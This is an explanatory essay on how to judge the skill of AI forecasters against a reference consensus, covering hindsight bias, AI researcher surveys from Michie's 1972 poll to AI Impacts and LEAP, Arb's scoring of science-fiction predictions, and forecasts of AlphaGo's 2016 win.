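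This happened in the best-known study of expert forecasting, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock published in 2005. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports that he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on matters such as the risk of war and the growth of emerging markets. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules that always predicted more of the same.

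### The candidates

Stories about AI pioneers often include the claim that everybody laughed at them. Comparing the pioneers' forecasts with the public's beliefs would test that claim directly. But most people had never considered whether a program could win at Go, so a forecaster could outscore them just by having read about the subject.

AI researchers at large are closer to the "informed people" whose beliefs make up a consensus, and surveys have recorded some of their views. But many of them know little about the particular question, and knowing how to build a system differs from knowing when somebody will build it. Tetlock's experts were overconfident and struggled to outperform even simple statistical models, but they were still harder to beat than laypeople. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, concludes from the same study that experts are bad forecasters and others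 are worse.

Specialists in the subfield know the most, but there may be only a few dozen of them. People also tend to enter a subfield because they expect it to succeed, so specialists in a method are probably more optimistic about it than equally well-informed people who chose to work on something else. A forecaster whose beliefs matched theirs may have been well ahead of the rest of the AI field.

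Forecasting crowds give dated probabilities on carefully worded questions. How hard they are to beat depends on who is in them. The benchmark ForecastBench reports results for two groups, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes as the general public and expert "superforecasters". *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists Brier scores of 0.121 for the public and 0.096 for the superforecasters. A forecaster who scored 0.11 on the same questions would have a skill of +0.09 against the public and −0.15 against the superforecasters.

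Members of a crowd also copy each other. David Johnston, who forecast on a Metaculus question about the arrival of weakly general AI, said he tended to defer somewhat to the community. At one point his forecast was 2034 and the community's was 2042, and without that deference he might have been even further from the community. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that "matching" a human crowd proves nothing about an AI system that could look up the crowd's numbers, and the same is true of a person who could look them up.

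Betting markets have similar strengths, and their traders lose money when they are wrong. But the markets work poorly for distant events. At 5% interest, a contract that pays a dollar in ten years is worth 61 cents today even to a trader who is certain to collect, so its price understates the probability traders assign to the event. Markets also work poorly for estimating the risk that AI will kill everyone, because nobody could collect on that bet.

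A trend line can't show whether a forecaster disagreed with anyone, because it isn't a belief. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on memories of what people thought. But it needs a series of past measurements, and someone who already knows the outcome can choose the series, the starting year and the shape of the curve.

Comparing a forecaster with a named rival is straightforward if both addressed the same question, but the result depends as much on the rival as on the forecaster. Christiano thought Yudkowsky had clearly beaten Hanson on how optimistic to be about AI progress, and added that Hanson looked "unusually bad" on that point. In the same discussion, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who had defended Yudkowsky's record against Hanson's, agreed that people who had long based their AI forecasts on the brain's computing power had done "much better than Yudkowsky".

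Comparing a forecaster with their own community isolates what the individual adds, because the community has usually read the same things and worried about the same questions. Garfinkel suggested something close to this in a footnote to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He thought people could do better than deferring to Yudkowsky by giving a lot of weight to the average view of smart people who had spent a reasonable amount of time on AI risk. He warned that this group might overestimate the risk, since people who find the subject alarming are more likely to spend time on it.

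### Weak, late and divided references

Hydrologists have studied the effect of a weak reference more thoroughly than anyone in AI. Pappenberger, Ramos and colleagues (2015), in *How do I know if my forecasts are better?*, reviewed 120 papers on river forecasting and found that most evaluations used a single, arbitrarily chosen benchmark. They then tried 23 benchmarks on the European Flood Awareness System to see which were "toughest to beat". The long-run average flow of each river, which the system's operators had used in some of their evaluations, was very easy to beat and produced what the researchers call "naïve skill". For forecasts one day ahead, the toughest benchmark fed the latest observed weather into the river model and assumed it would continue. From three days ahead, it was tougher to use the weather from the same date in each of the past 20 years instead. Similarly, a reference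 that is hard for AI forecasters to beat over one year may be easy to beat over ten.

Yudkowsky used a weak reference when defending himself against Jotto999. In April 2022 he had mocked a five-year shortening of Metaculus's date for weakly general AI. When the date moved again a month later, he claimed a successful advance prediction, because his remark had implied another such move within three years. This looks like foresight only when compared with a forecast that the date would stay put. The commenter artifex replied that most Metaculus users would have predicted the move too, and gave an 80% chance of yet another five-year shortening in the following three years. Against a reference of 80%, a correct prediction scores at most 0.32 bits. The date kept moving in both directions and, by artifex's account, was 2036 at one point in July 2022, 2043 that September, and later 2038.

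With swings that large, the date of the reference matters as much as the people in it. Suppose a crowd gives an event 20% in January and 60% in June, after an impressive demonstration in March, and the event then happens. A forecaster who said 30% in January scores 0.58 bits against the January crowd but −1 bit against the June one, although he could not have seen the demonstration. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing each forecast with the median of the 11 forecasts that other people made just before it. This slightly favours the forecaster, because the 11 earlier forecasts may not reflect some recent news.

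Forecasters can also have unequal information on the same day. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) counts a fact as available only once someone has published it. If a quarter has ended but the GDP estimate isn't out, a forecaster can't be expected to know the figure. By that rule, it is unfair to compare an outsider with researchers who have seen their laboratory's unpublished results.

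An average can misrepresent a split field. If half of the researchers give an event 5% and the other half 95%, their mean is 50%, which none of them believes. If the event happens, someone who gave it 90% gains 0.85 bits against the mean, but gains 4.17 bits against the sceptics and loses 0.08 against the believers. The median is no safer, since in a field of 101 people one person changing sides can move it from 5% to 95%. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) uses two measures that would detect the split, one for how uncertain the average forecast is and another for how far the forecasts differ. The split field would score the same as a field where everyone says 50% on the first measure, but very differently on the second. In a split field it is better to report a score against each camp, along with the camp's size, than a single score against an average.

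### When the forecaster has changed the reference

Suppose a founder gives an event a 60% chance when the people around him give it 10%. Over ten years he persuades many of them, and the group's estimate rises to 50%. Then the event happens. He scores 2.58 bits against the group's original estimate, but only 0.26 against its final one. The difference of 2.32 bits, log₂(50/10), is how much the group improved its own score by changing its estimate. If the group moved because of him, comparing him with its final estimate penalizes him for being persuasive and makes him look unoriginal.

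Something similar may apply to Yudkowsky. Kokotajlo recalled that about a decade earlier, the median opinion in their community had been that AGI was plausibly important but 50 to 100 years away. By 2022, much of the community expected it far sooner. To credit a founder fairly, the beliefs used for comparison should date from before he had much influence or come from a group he never reached.

Ngo thought it counted in Yudkowsky's favour that the effective altruism community had moved strongly in his direction over the previous decade, and called this "much more compelling evidence" than anything in Garfinkel's post. Garfinkel answered with a thought experiment in which Yudkowsky wrote all the same things but published none of them, and a freak magnetic storm put the same ideas into his would-be readers' heads. Yudkowsky would have had no influence, but his beliefs would have been just as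 accurate, so Garfinkel saw no reason to defer to him any less. Another participant objected that the thought experiment left out the fact that many smart people had thought about Yudkowsky's opinions and come to agree with them.

That objection seems correct, but the strength of agreement as evidence depends on how people came to agree. One commenter cited Nate Soares, then the executive director of Yudkowsky's institute, as another very capable person who estimated the danger similarly. Somebody replied that a person who disagreed would probably never have become director. Agreement is better evidence when it comes from someone who used to disagree than from a recruit. Garfinkel mentioned Holden Karnofsky, who had publicly dismissed AI risk before he came to take it seriously, and who then wrote an analysis of why he had been dismissive. Cases where people moved away from a founder's views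 must count too, and Garfinkel observed that many people in the field no longer found the arguments for a sudden takeoff compelling.

Once we know whether an event happened, the outcome is much stronger evidence than the shift in the community's beliefs. Comparing the founder's forecasts with beliefs from before he influenced the community is then enough to give him credit. For claims that nobody can check yet, such as the chance of human extinction, the judgment of former sceptics is useful. But it is evidence about his arguments, and adding it to a score in bits would mix that evidence with a measure of how accurate his forecasts were.

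### False skill from pooled questions

Even a well-chosen group gives misleading results if a single number represents its views on every question. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagined two small islands where no forecast can do better than stating the local climate. They generated 40,000 days of temperatures for each island and drew the forecasts at random from the same local climate, so the forecasts had no skill. But when they pooled the two islands and tested how well the forecasts predicted temperatures above zero, three standard measures all showed positive skill. The apparent skill was higher the more the two climates differed, because the pooled reference gave both islands a 50% chance of temperatures above zero every day.

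The earlier list of 95% and 5% questions produced false skill in the same way. If the base rates are 90% and 10%, a forecaster who only states them has a Brier score of 0.09, against 0.25 for a reference that always gives the pooled rate of 50%, so the apparent skill is 0.64. For base rates of b and 1 − b, the false skill is (2b − 1)², which is 0.16 at 70% and 30% and 0.96 at 99% and 1%. Scoring in bits has the same problem. On the 90% and 10% questions, the forecaster gains about half a bit per question on average, and after 20 questions would seem to deserve more than 1,000 times as much trust as the reference.

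False skill also makes real differences in skill harder to see. An expert who scored 0.06 on the 90% and 10% questions would have a third less error than someone who only stated the base rates. Against the pooled reference, however, the expert's skill is 0.76 and the ignorant forecaster's is 0.64, so both look good. Hamill and Juras found a similar distortion in actual rain forecasts for the United States. One common skill measure gave about 0.415 when they pooled the whole country and about 0.28 when they first grouped places by how often it rained heavily.

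Hamill and Juras's main remedy is to score each group of similar cases against its own base rate. One can then combine the groups into a single score by comparing total errors or by averaging the groups' skill scores, and the two results can differ a lot. Suppose the consensus gives 50% on half of the questions and 95% on the rest, where 95% of the events happen. A forecaster who is perfect on the first half and copies the consensus on the second has a skill of about 0.84 from total errors but 0.5 from averaging, because the consensus makes most of its errors on the uncertain questions. Averaging is closer to what most people would expect, but Hamill and Juras caution that outliers can distort it when samples are small. For the short lists of questions typical of AI forecasting, totals are safer, provided that each question has its own reference probability.

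When people have answered different questions, another option is to subtract an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score on that question. ForecastBench used a score of this kind for its official ranking until March 2026, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). Whatever the method, Hamill and Juras recommend first checking that a forecaster who only states the base rates gets a skill of zero.

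### Fixing the reference in advance

Anyone who knows the outcome and has eight kinds of reference to choose from can probably find one that makes the forecaster look good and another that makes it look bad. The best protection is to choose before looking at the results. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* does this by registering its accuracy measures in advance, and *Evolving with Open Worlds* sorts questions by difficulty and disagreement using only the forecasts.

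For AlphaGo or deep learning, it is too late to choose a comparison group before the outcome is known. The next best thing is a written rule that would be the same if the outcome had been different. It should specify which group counts, how close to the date of the forecast its views must be, and what to do if the group was split. The choice of group should follow from the claim. If a forecaster's admirers say he was right when most experts were wrong, he has to be compared with experts, and beating the public wouldn't support that claim. The same rule must then apply to all his forecasts on the subject, including the ones his admirers don't mention.

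A single reference is rarely enough. Pappenberger and colleagues recommended that the flood service routinely use three, because no single benchmark was the hardest to beat in all conditions. For a claim about AI, a sensible set would be researchers in general, specialists or a forecasting crowd, and a trend line where one exists, each with its date and its own score. For the 30% forecast, these comparisons would show that the forecaster was ahead of the public but behind the people who knew the subject best.

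## Reconstructing what people believed at the time

A rule about whose beliefs to use as the reference helps only if somebody wrote those beliefs down. For most of AI's history hardly anyone did, and claims about what "most experts thought" tend to rest on a few famous quotations or someone's memory. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review of old forecasting exercises by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was limited by the same problem. Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge, few included a probability, and most could not be compared with a baseline.

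A rough reconstruction is still possible if the scorer takes the steps in this order.

1. Fix the date and the exact question. The date is the day on which the forecaster spoke, and the question should be one that a stranger could settle, such as whether computers will show adult human-level intelligence by 1992.
2. Collect only records that people made before they knew the outcome. Include people who turned out to be wrong and people who mentioned the subject only in passing.
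3. Turn the records into a probability range by working out the lowest and highest probabilities that fit them.
4. Show the records and the range to someone who doesn't know whose forecast is on trial, and ask whether the one follows from the other.
5. Report the forecaster's score against both ends of the range, and say what the records leave out.

### A range from 1972

A 1972 survey by the British AI researcher Donald Michie makes a good exercise for the third step. It is the earliest expert survey that Muehlhauser could find for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016). Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Of these, 27% expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected them to take longer. Michie doesn't seem to have asked how confident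 they were.

The 27% is a share of people, and the probability that the consensus gave to human-level AI arriving by 1992 could have been quite different. Suppose each person picked the period in which they thought the chance of human-level AI would pass 50%. Then everyone in the first group gave at least 50% to its arrival by 1992, and everyone else gave at most 50%. The average probability could have been anywhere from 13.5% (0.27 × 0.5) to 63.5% (0.27 + 0.73 × 0.5).

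The reference probability that human-level AI would not arrive by 1992 was between 36.5% and 86.5%, and it did not arrive. A sceptic who had put 95% on that outcome in 1972 would earn between 0.14 and 1.38 bits. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose book *What Computers Can't Do* came out that year, stated no probability, but he could have earned at most 1.45 bits on this question, even if he had been certain. The ends of the range are unlikely because they require everyone in a group to be at the same extreme. A scorer may reasonably narrow the range, as long as they explain how.

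### What memory does to a forecast

The second step excludes recollections, even honest ones, because of hindsight bias. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974; journal version 1975), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested how well people remember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, students at two Israeli universities gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Some groups got an unannounced second questionnaire two weeks later, and others got it after several months. They had to give the same probabilities again or, if they had forgotten them, the ones they would have given before the trip. They then marked which outcomes they believed had happened.

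About three quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they thought had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The opposite error, remembering too low a probability for things that hadn't happened, was much weaker, and only 57% of the students showed it.

Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted lines to the typical answers, which show how large the shift was. For events that students believed had happened, the remembered probability was about 54% plus 0.37 times the original. For events they believed hadn't happened, it was about 7% plus 0.63 times the original. An outcome originally given 20% would therefore be remembered as about 61% if students believed it had happened, and about 20% if they believed it hadn't.

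A shift of that size would erase the 1.58 bits that Ben earned by giving the game-playing program 60% when the consensus gave it 20%. If the scorer had relied on people's memories, and these had drifted as the students' did, the reference would have been 61% and Ben would have scored −0.03 bits. Students remembering Nixon's travels differ greatly from AI researchers remembering their field, so the exact figures won't carry over. But a drift in the same direction would lower the scores of forecasters who were right when others were wrong, because the others will tend to remember having half expected the outcome.

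Another group in the experiment had made no forecasts beforehand and tried to reconstruct what they would have said. They were in the same position as a historian, and they showed much the same bias. In earlier work, Fischhoff told people how events turned out and asked them to answer as if they didn't know. They still gave those outcomes higher probabilities than people who really didn't know.

This weakens the fourth step of the procedure. Hiding the forecaster's name from the checker prevents favouritism, but the checker still knows how things turned out, and an instruction to ignore that probably won't help much. For an obscure question, the scorer may be able to find a checker who never heard the answer. For a famous one, the scorer can mix in records about similar events that never happened and see whether the checker raises the range mainly for the events that happened.

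### The reputation of the early optimists

Muehlhauser's 2016 study is the most careful attempt to apply the second step to AI. He asked whether the field had a history of hype that should make people discount current forecasts, and in particular whether the first AI researchers all expected human-level machines within a couple of decades. He read several histories of AI, then tracked down the original sources of many predictions to read them in context.

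Muehlhauser found that the optimism was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would bring about an explosion in science by 1978. But Muehlhauser concluded that people commonly exaggerate how extreme the best-known predictions were. In his most famous line, from 1960, Simon predicted that machines would be capable within twenty years of "doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in some manual work and some kinds of problem-solving, so it isn't clear that he meant human-level AI.

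An even more extreme quotation may have been invented. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "three to eight years". Minsky vehemently denied saying it. A researcher who had spent time with the journalist said that many of the article's quotations were made up or out of context, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong. Muehlhauser couldn't establish what Minsky believed in 1970. Michie's survey two years later is much better evidence of what the field believed, and most of his respondents expected to wait more than 20 years. If a scorer took the *Life* quotation as the consensus and read it as a 90% chance by 1978, any confident sceptic could gain 3.3 bits for disagreeing with a view that few researchers may have held.

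The written record is also lopsided. Most early AI papers contain nothing about when human-level AI would arrive, and Muehlhauser thought sceptics may have had less reason than Simon and Minsky to write about it. He examined a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Contractors working with Yudkowsky's institute had assembled the collection, and Yudkowsky belonged to the circle of futurists. Muehlhauser suspected that people with other social networks, such as in machine learning, would have found quite different forecasts.

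The same collection contains only three forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, although the AI industry boomed in the 1980s. Muehlhauser attributes this to the boom being mostly about expert systems, programs that handle a narrow job such as configuring computer orders. The term "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel at which senior AI researchers worried that expectations were too high. It would be badly wrong to infer from the money going into AI that the consensus among experts in 1984 was that human-level machines would arrive soon.

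Researchers can sound more optimistic or more cautious in public than they really are. Patrick Winston of MIT recalled in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". After the disappointments of the 1970s, they had a reason to sound cautious. Where they exist, private letters and anonymous surveys are better evidence of what researchers believed than press interviews.

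Muehlhauser also read Dreyfus's 1965 critique of AI and thought it largely correct. He guessed that he would have found it persuasive at the time. He admitted, as anyone doing this work should, that he would never know what it was like to read it without knowing how the next 50 years went.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Muehlhauser knew of no expert survey on human-level AI between Michie's and one in 2005. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked experts in 2012 and 2013 when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the experts as a group gave it roughly a 50% chance of arriving by the middle of the century.

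The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, and covers people who have published at leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, from AI Impacts, reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest round. That round came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024, as the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio points out in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It is therefore a reference for forecasts made around the end of 2024, and a poor one for forecasts made in 2026.

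The best-known result is the year by which respondents collectively give a 50% chance that unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 that year was 2061, 45 years away. By December 2024 it was 2042, 18 years away. AI Impacts also asks when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and respondents give much later dates.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
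|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. On a strict reading, the date forecast for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey aren't sure why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and in how the questions are asked may explain some of it.

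The gap between the survey's forecasts for tasks and occupations strongly affects scores. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, gives a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives about 30% by 2037. The chance of machines doing every occupation doesn't reach 10% until 2037. Suppose someone in 2023 gave a 30% chance to "human-level AI" by 2037, and by then machines can do every task and occupation. That forecaster earns nothing against the task forecast and 1.58 bits against the occupation forecast, although both came from the same survey.

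The form of the question can matter too. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year by which a milestone will have a given probability, and others for the probability that it will happen by a given year. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, early rounds showed that answers were sensitive to seemingly unimportant wording choices, so later rounds kept all the versions and assigned people to them at random. To combine the answers into a single curve, an analyst has to fit a probability distribution to each person's reply and then combine the distributions. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) stresses that both steps take judgement. Even the published figures for the 2022 survey differ slightly, with Portfolio giving 2059 and the paper on the 2023 survey implying 2060.

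A single date also hides disagreement. AI Impacts noted that individual respondents in 2023 differed a lot, so the earlier warning about averaging a split field applies here. Its *FAQ* also discusses the concern that people with little practice in probabilities may say 5% when they mean something tiny, such as 0.01%. Replacing 5% with 0.01% would raise the maximum score for foreseeing the event from 4.3 bits to 13.3.

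### Who didn't answer

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. In the 2024 round, 2,052 of 19,874 replied, or about 10%, and AI Impacts then removed some whom it had invited by mistake. Low response rates are normal for surveys of this size (a rival survey of AI researchers had a rate of only 4%), but they can still make the results unreliable. If 15% answer, half of them make up only 7.5% of the people invited, so without assumptions about those who didn't answer, the median for everyone invited could lie almost anywhere.

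Trust in the results has to rest on what is known about the people who didn't take part. AI Impacts described the 2023 topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about risk wouldn't be especially likely to join or decline. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia took part at 84% of the average rate, and they expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than others did, so fuller participation from them would have made the overall forecast earlier.

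That makes a large bias in the timelines unlikely, though it doesn't exclude one. AI Impacts' strongest check concerns the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster. Researchers who had hardly thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave this the same median chance, 5%, as the whole sample did. This shows that people worried about extinction weren't responsible for the 5% figure, but it is weaker evidence about the timelines.

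A more serious gap has opened since. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which the survey draws its names. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the people at frontier labs. The sample is too small to measure the difference, but it suggests that a survey of published authors is a weak guide to what the people building the most advanced systems believed.

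Two aspects of how the survey is run complicate comparisons over time. The pool grew from authors at two conferences in 2022 to authors at six venues in 2023, and the largest drop in the median came between those two rounds. The invitation also links to earlier surveys, so respondents can look up the previous consensus before answering.

### Testing a remembered consensus

In a 2022 comment on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Kokotajlo recalled that the median opinion in his community a decade earlier had put AGI 50 to 100 years off. He presented this as an impression from about nine years of reading LessWrong and about seven years of talking to people in the community. He therefore started reading around 2013 and talking to people around 2015, after part of the period he described. The second step excludes this kind of recollection as evidence, but it can still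 be compared with surveys.

The 50 to 100 years Kokotajlo recalls, counted from 2012, would be 2062 to 2112. In about 2012, Müller and Bostrom's experts gave a 50% chance by mid-century, less than 40 years away. The AI Impacts respondents of 2016 gave 2061, 45 years away. Both dates are earlier than his range. But even in 2022, respondents asked about occupations gave a date more than 140 years away, so survey results can be earlier or later than the range he recalls, depending on the wording of the question.

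The surveys also covered a different population. They asked AI experts, while Kokotajlo was talking about rationalists and effective altruists, many of whom had joined the community because they took advanced AI seriously. They might have expected it sooner than the experts did, which would make 50 to 100 years look too late. Testing that guess would require answers that the community itself gave at the time.

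If his memory is wrong, hindsight bias is probably not the cause. By 2022 he expected AGI in the 2020s or 2030s, so hindsight bias would normally have led him to remember the community's earlier view as closer to his own than it was. But a consensus that AGI was far off did suit his argument that Yudkowsky's old claims about AGI had held up better than other people's.

We can roughly estimate how much the choice between the survey and Kokotajlo's memory affects scores. Assume that AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year if it hasn't arrived already. Seen from 2012, the survey's median of 2050 then implies a 34% chance of AGI by 2035. A median 75 years away, in the middle of Kokotajlo's range, implies 19%. If AGI does arrive by 2035, a forecaster will score 0.84 bits higher against the memory than against the survey, which is more than half of what Ben scored for his best forecast.

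### Platforms, bets and textbooks

Forecasting platforms avoid most of these problems because they record dated probabilities. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 111 questions about AI that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. The questions had horizons of between six months and more than six years, and 69 had resolved by June 2023. Such records are the best available for recent claims, but they are no use for claims made before the questions opened.

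Some older surveys can partly fill the gap, because they asked about specific achievements as well as human-level AI. For each milestone in the 2016 AI Impacts survey, Levermore (2023) lists the median number of years until respondents gave it a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A scorer can interpolate between these points to get a reference probability for most dates. But this probability doesn't directly apply to a forecast that somebody will reach the milestone by a certain date, because a milestone may be feasible for years before anyone bothers to reach it.

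A bet puts a bound on each bettor's belief. If one person stakes $100 against another's $400 that an event will happen, the first presumably thinks its chance is at least 20% and the second thinks it is at most 20%. The sceptic's real figure might be 15% or 0.1%. Bettors are also unrepresentative, since people who share the consensus have little reason to bet with each other. A well-documented bet shows that two views existed and roughly what probability separated them, but not how many people held either one.

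Textbooks are better evidence of what a field as a whole accepted. They lag by some years and almost never contain probabilities, so at best they support a phrase like "well below 50%". The edition matters because later editions describe a period in hindsight. In 2010, for example, a leading AI textbook headed its account of 1952 to 1969 "Early enthusiasm, great expectations" and its account of 1966 to 1973 "A dose of reality". Histories differ even on the mood of a period. Some date the first AI winter from about 1973, while Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher, called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

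### Claims without numbers

For many old predictions there is no survey, platform question or bet, so the scorer can only judge how surprising the prediction would have been. Arb Research, a consultancy, did this on a large scale in 2022, when Holden Karnofsky commissioned it to check the predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb extracted hundreds of predictions from their essays, books and interviews, leaving out their fiction. It gave a prediction two points if it was clearly right, one if ambiguous or a near miss, and none if clearly wrong. Asimov and Clarke each got about half right, and Heinlein about 35%.

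Arb also rated how difficult each prediction had been, from 1 to 5. A 1 meant the prediction was already common knowledge, a 2 that experts generally expected it, and a 3 that it was speculation following an existing trend. Predictions that went beyond the trend or were oddly detailed got a 4, and those with no trend to go on got a 5. The ratings are in effect a five-level measure of the consensus at the time. They separate forecasters like Ann, whose predictions would all be 2s, from people who said something new.

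The ratings can't be converted into bits without further assumptions. A correct prediction rated 5 is worth up to 4.3 bits if the rating means that informed people would have given it a 5% chance, and up to 6.6 bits if it means 1%. The raters also knew how each prediction had turned out, as Fischhoff and Beyth's students did when they made their errors. People disagreed about individual ratings too. Karnofsky objected when one prediction dropped to a 3, because he found it more impressive than others by the same writer that had kept their 4s.

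Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent gathering the texts. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, tried to do the rest with less labor by using language models. Arb had recorded 14 predictions from a newspaper article by Asimov, and Spicer's model extracted 15. He could match ten of Arb's 14 to the model's, and Arb and the model gave the same score to seven of those. He didn't try to automate the difficulty ratings, which he expected to be "trickier". That seems right, because a model needs information about later events to decide whether a prediction came true, but would have to ignore that information to decide how hard the prediction was.

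One way around this would be to use a language model trained only on text from before the date of the forecast, so that the outcome couldn't bias it. A scorer could get the model's probability for the exact question, or have it rate difficulty on Arb's scale, and could easily repeat this for hundreds of predictions. The model could also serve as the checker in the fourth step when a question is so famous that every human checker already knows the answer.

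Such a model would be an imperfect stand-in for past belief. Old web pages often contain later edits, and a single sentence about an event can reveal its outcome, so the scorer should first test the model for knowledge of other events from just after its cut-off. Earlier cut-offs also leave less text to train on. Even if every text were dated correctly, the model would learn only from people who wrote. A model limited to text from before 1972 would be trained on plenty of Simon and Minsky, but very little by the 42% of Michie's respondents who expected to wait more than 50 years. The scorer should therefore also give the model questions that were surveyed at the time and compare its answers with the survey results. If it can't reproduce Michie's result, its answers to questions that nobody surveyed shouldn't be given much weight.

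### Recording beliefs as people hold them

Future scorers should have an easier time because the Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that record numerical forecasts about AI from computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. The institute surveys the same experts each time, so a change in the median can't simply reflect a different set of people, as it might in the AI Impacts series.

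LEAP also provides more than one reference for the same date. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. For example, the experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. The median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies.

Even a record like this can be misread. One LEAP question described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked experts what share of the panel would eventually say that each was the closest match. The average answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, the same kind of mistake as reading Michie's 27% as a probability. After a critic known as titotal played a large part in pointing out the error, the institute restored the question's original wording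 in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*. It could do so because it still had the exact question, and anyone reusing the figure should copy the question along with it.

Records made at the time are also the best defence against hindsight. In one wave, LEAP's median expert forecast that the best AI system would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. If the experts' memories work like those of Fischhoff and Beyth's students, many will come to believe they had expected a score like that.

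## AlphaGo: how the verdict changes with the date and the crowd

AlphaGo's victory is one of the few famous surprises in AI for which people recorded probabilities beforehand. In March 2016 DeepMind's program beat Lee Sedol 4–1. Lynn, in a memo from the University of British Columbia, called Lee the dominant Go professional of the past decade. Someone who expected AlphaGo to win can look like a visionary or a follower, depending on when they made the forecast and which crowd the scorer compares it with.

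### "Maybe ten years"

In May 2014, *Wired* ran a long article on computer Go (American Go E-Journal, *Wired Magazine on "The Mystery of Go"*, 2014). Programs still needed a handicap of several extra stones on the board at the start to beat a top professional. The reporter asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," he said, adding that he did not like to make predictions.

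A Big Think summary of the article reads "Experts predict" and puts computer dominance "at least 10 years out". The summary turned one man's hedged guess into the opinion of a profession and changed his "maybe" to "at least". A scorer who found only the summary would set the reference too low and give forecasters too much credit.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar date that year in his book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at their recent rate of about one dan (a grade of playing strength) per year. In *Go-bot* (2014), Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, who had all worked on a leading Go program, rated the best programs as strong amateurs and noted that progress had slowed over the previous few years. They believed that programs would "eventually" match the best humans, but gave no date.

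To score a forecaster against "about a decade", we first have to turn it into a probability. If it means a 50% chance that a program will beat the champion within ten years, and the chance is the same every year, then the chance of a win within two years is 13%. But Bostrom was extrapolating steady improvement, which makes a very early win less likely. A bell curve centred on ten years, with a standard deviation of four, gives only 2%. Somebody who said 30% in mid-2014 would therefore have scored between 1.2 and 3.7 bits when AlphaGo won, and nobody could have scored more than about 5.5.

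The two-year deadline makes the forecaster's score look too good, because a scorer would choose it only after learning that the win came in 2016. With a six-year deadline, the same assumptions would give a probability of 16% to 34%, and a forecaster could earn at most 2.7 bits. The score also depends on what "champion" means. Lynn ranked Lee fourth in the world at the time of the match, and AlphaGo did not play a formal match against the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, until May 2017. If the champion is the top-ranked player, no program beat the champion within two years, and a forecaster who gave such a win 80% in 2014 would lose more than two bits.

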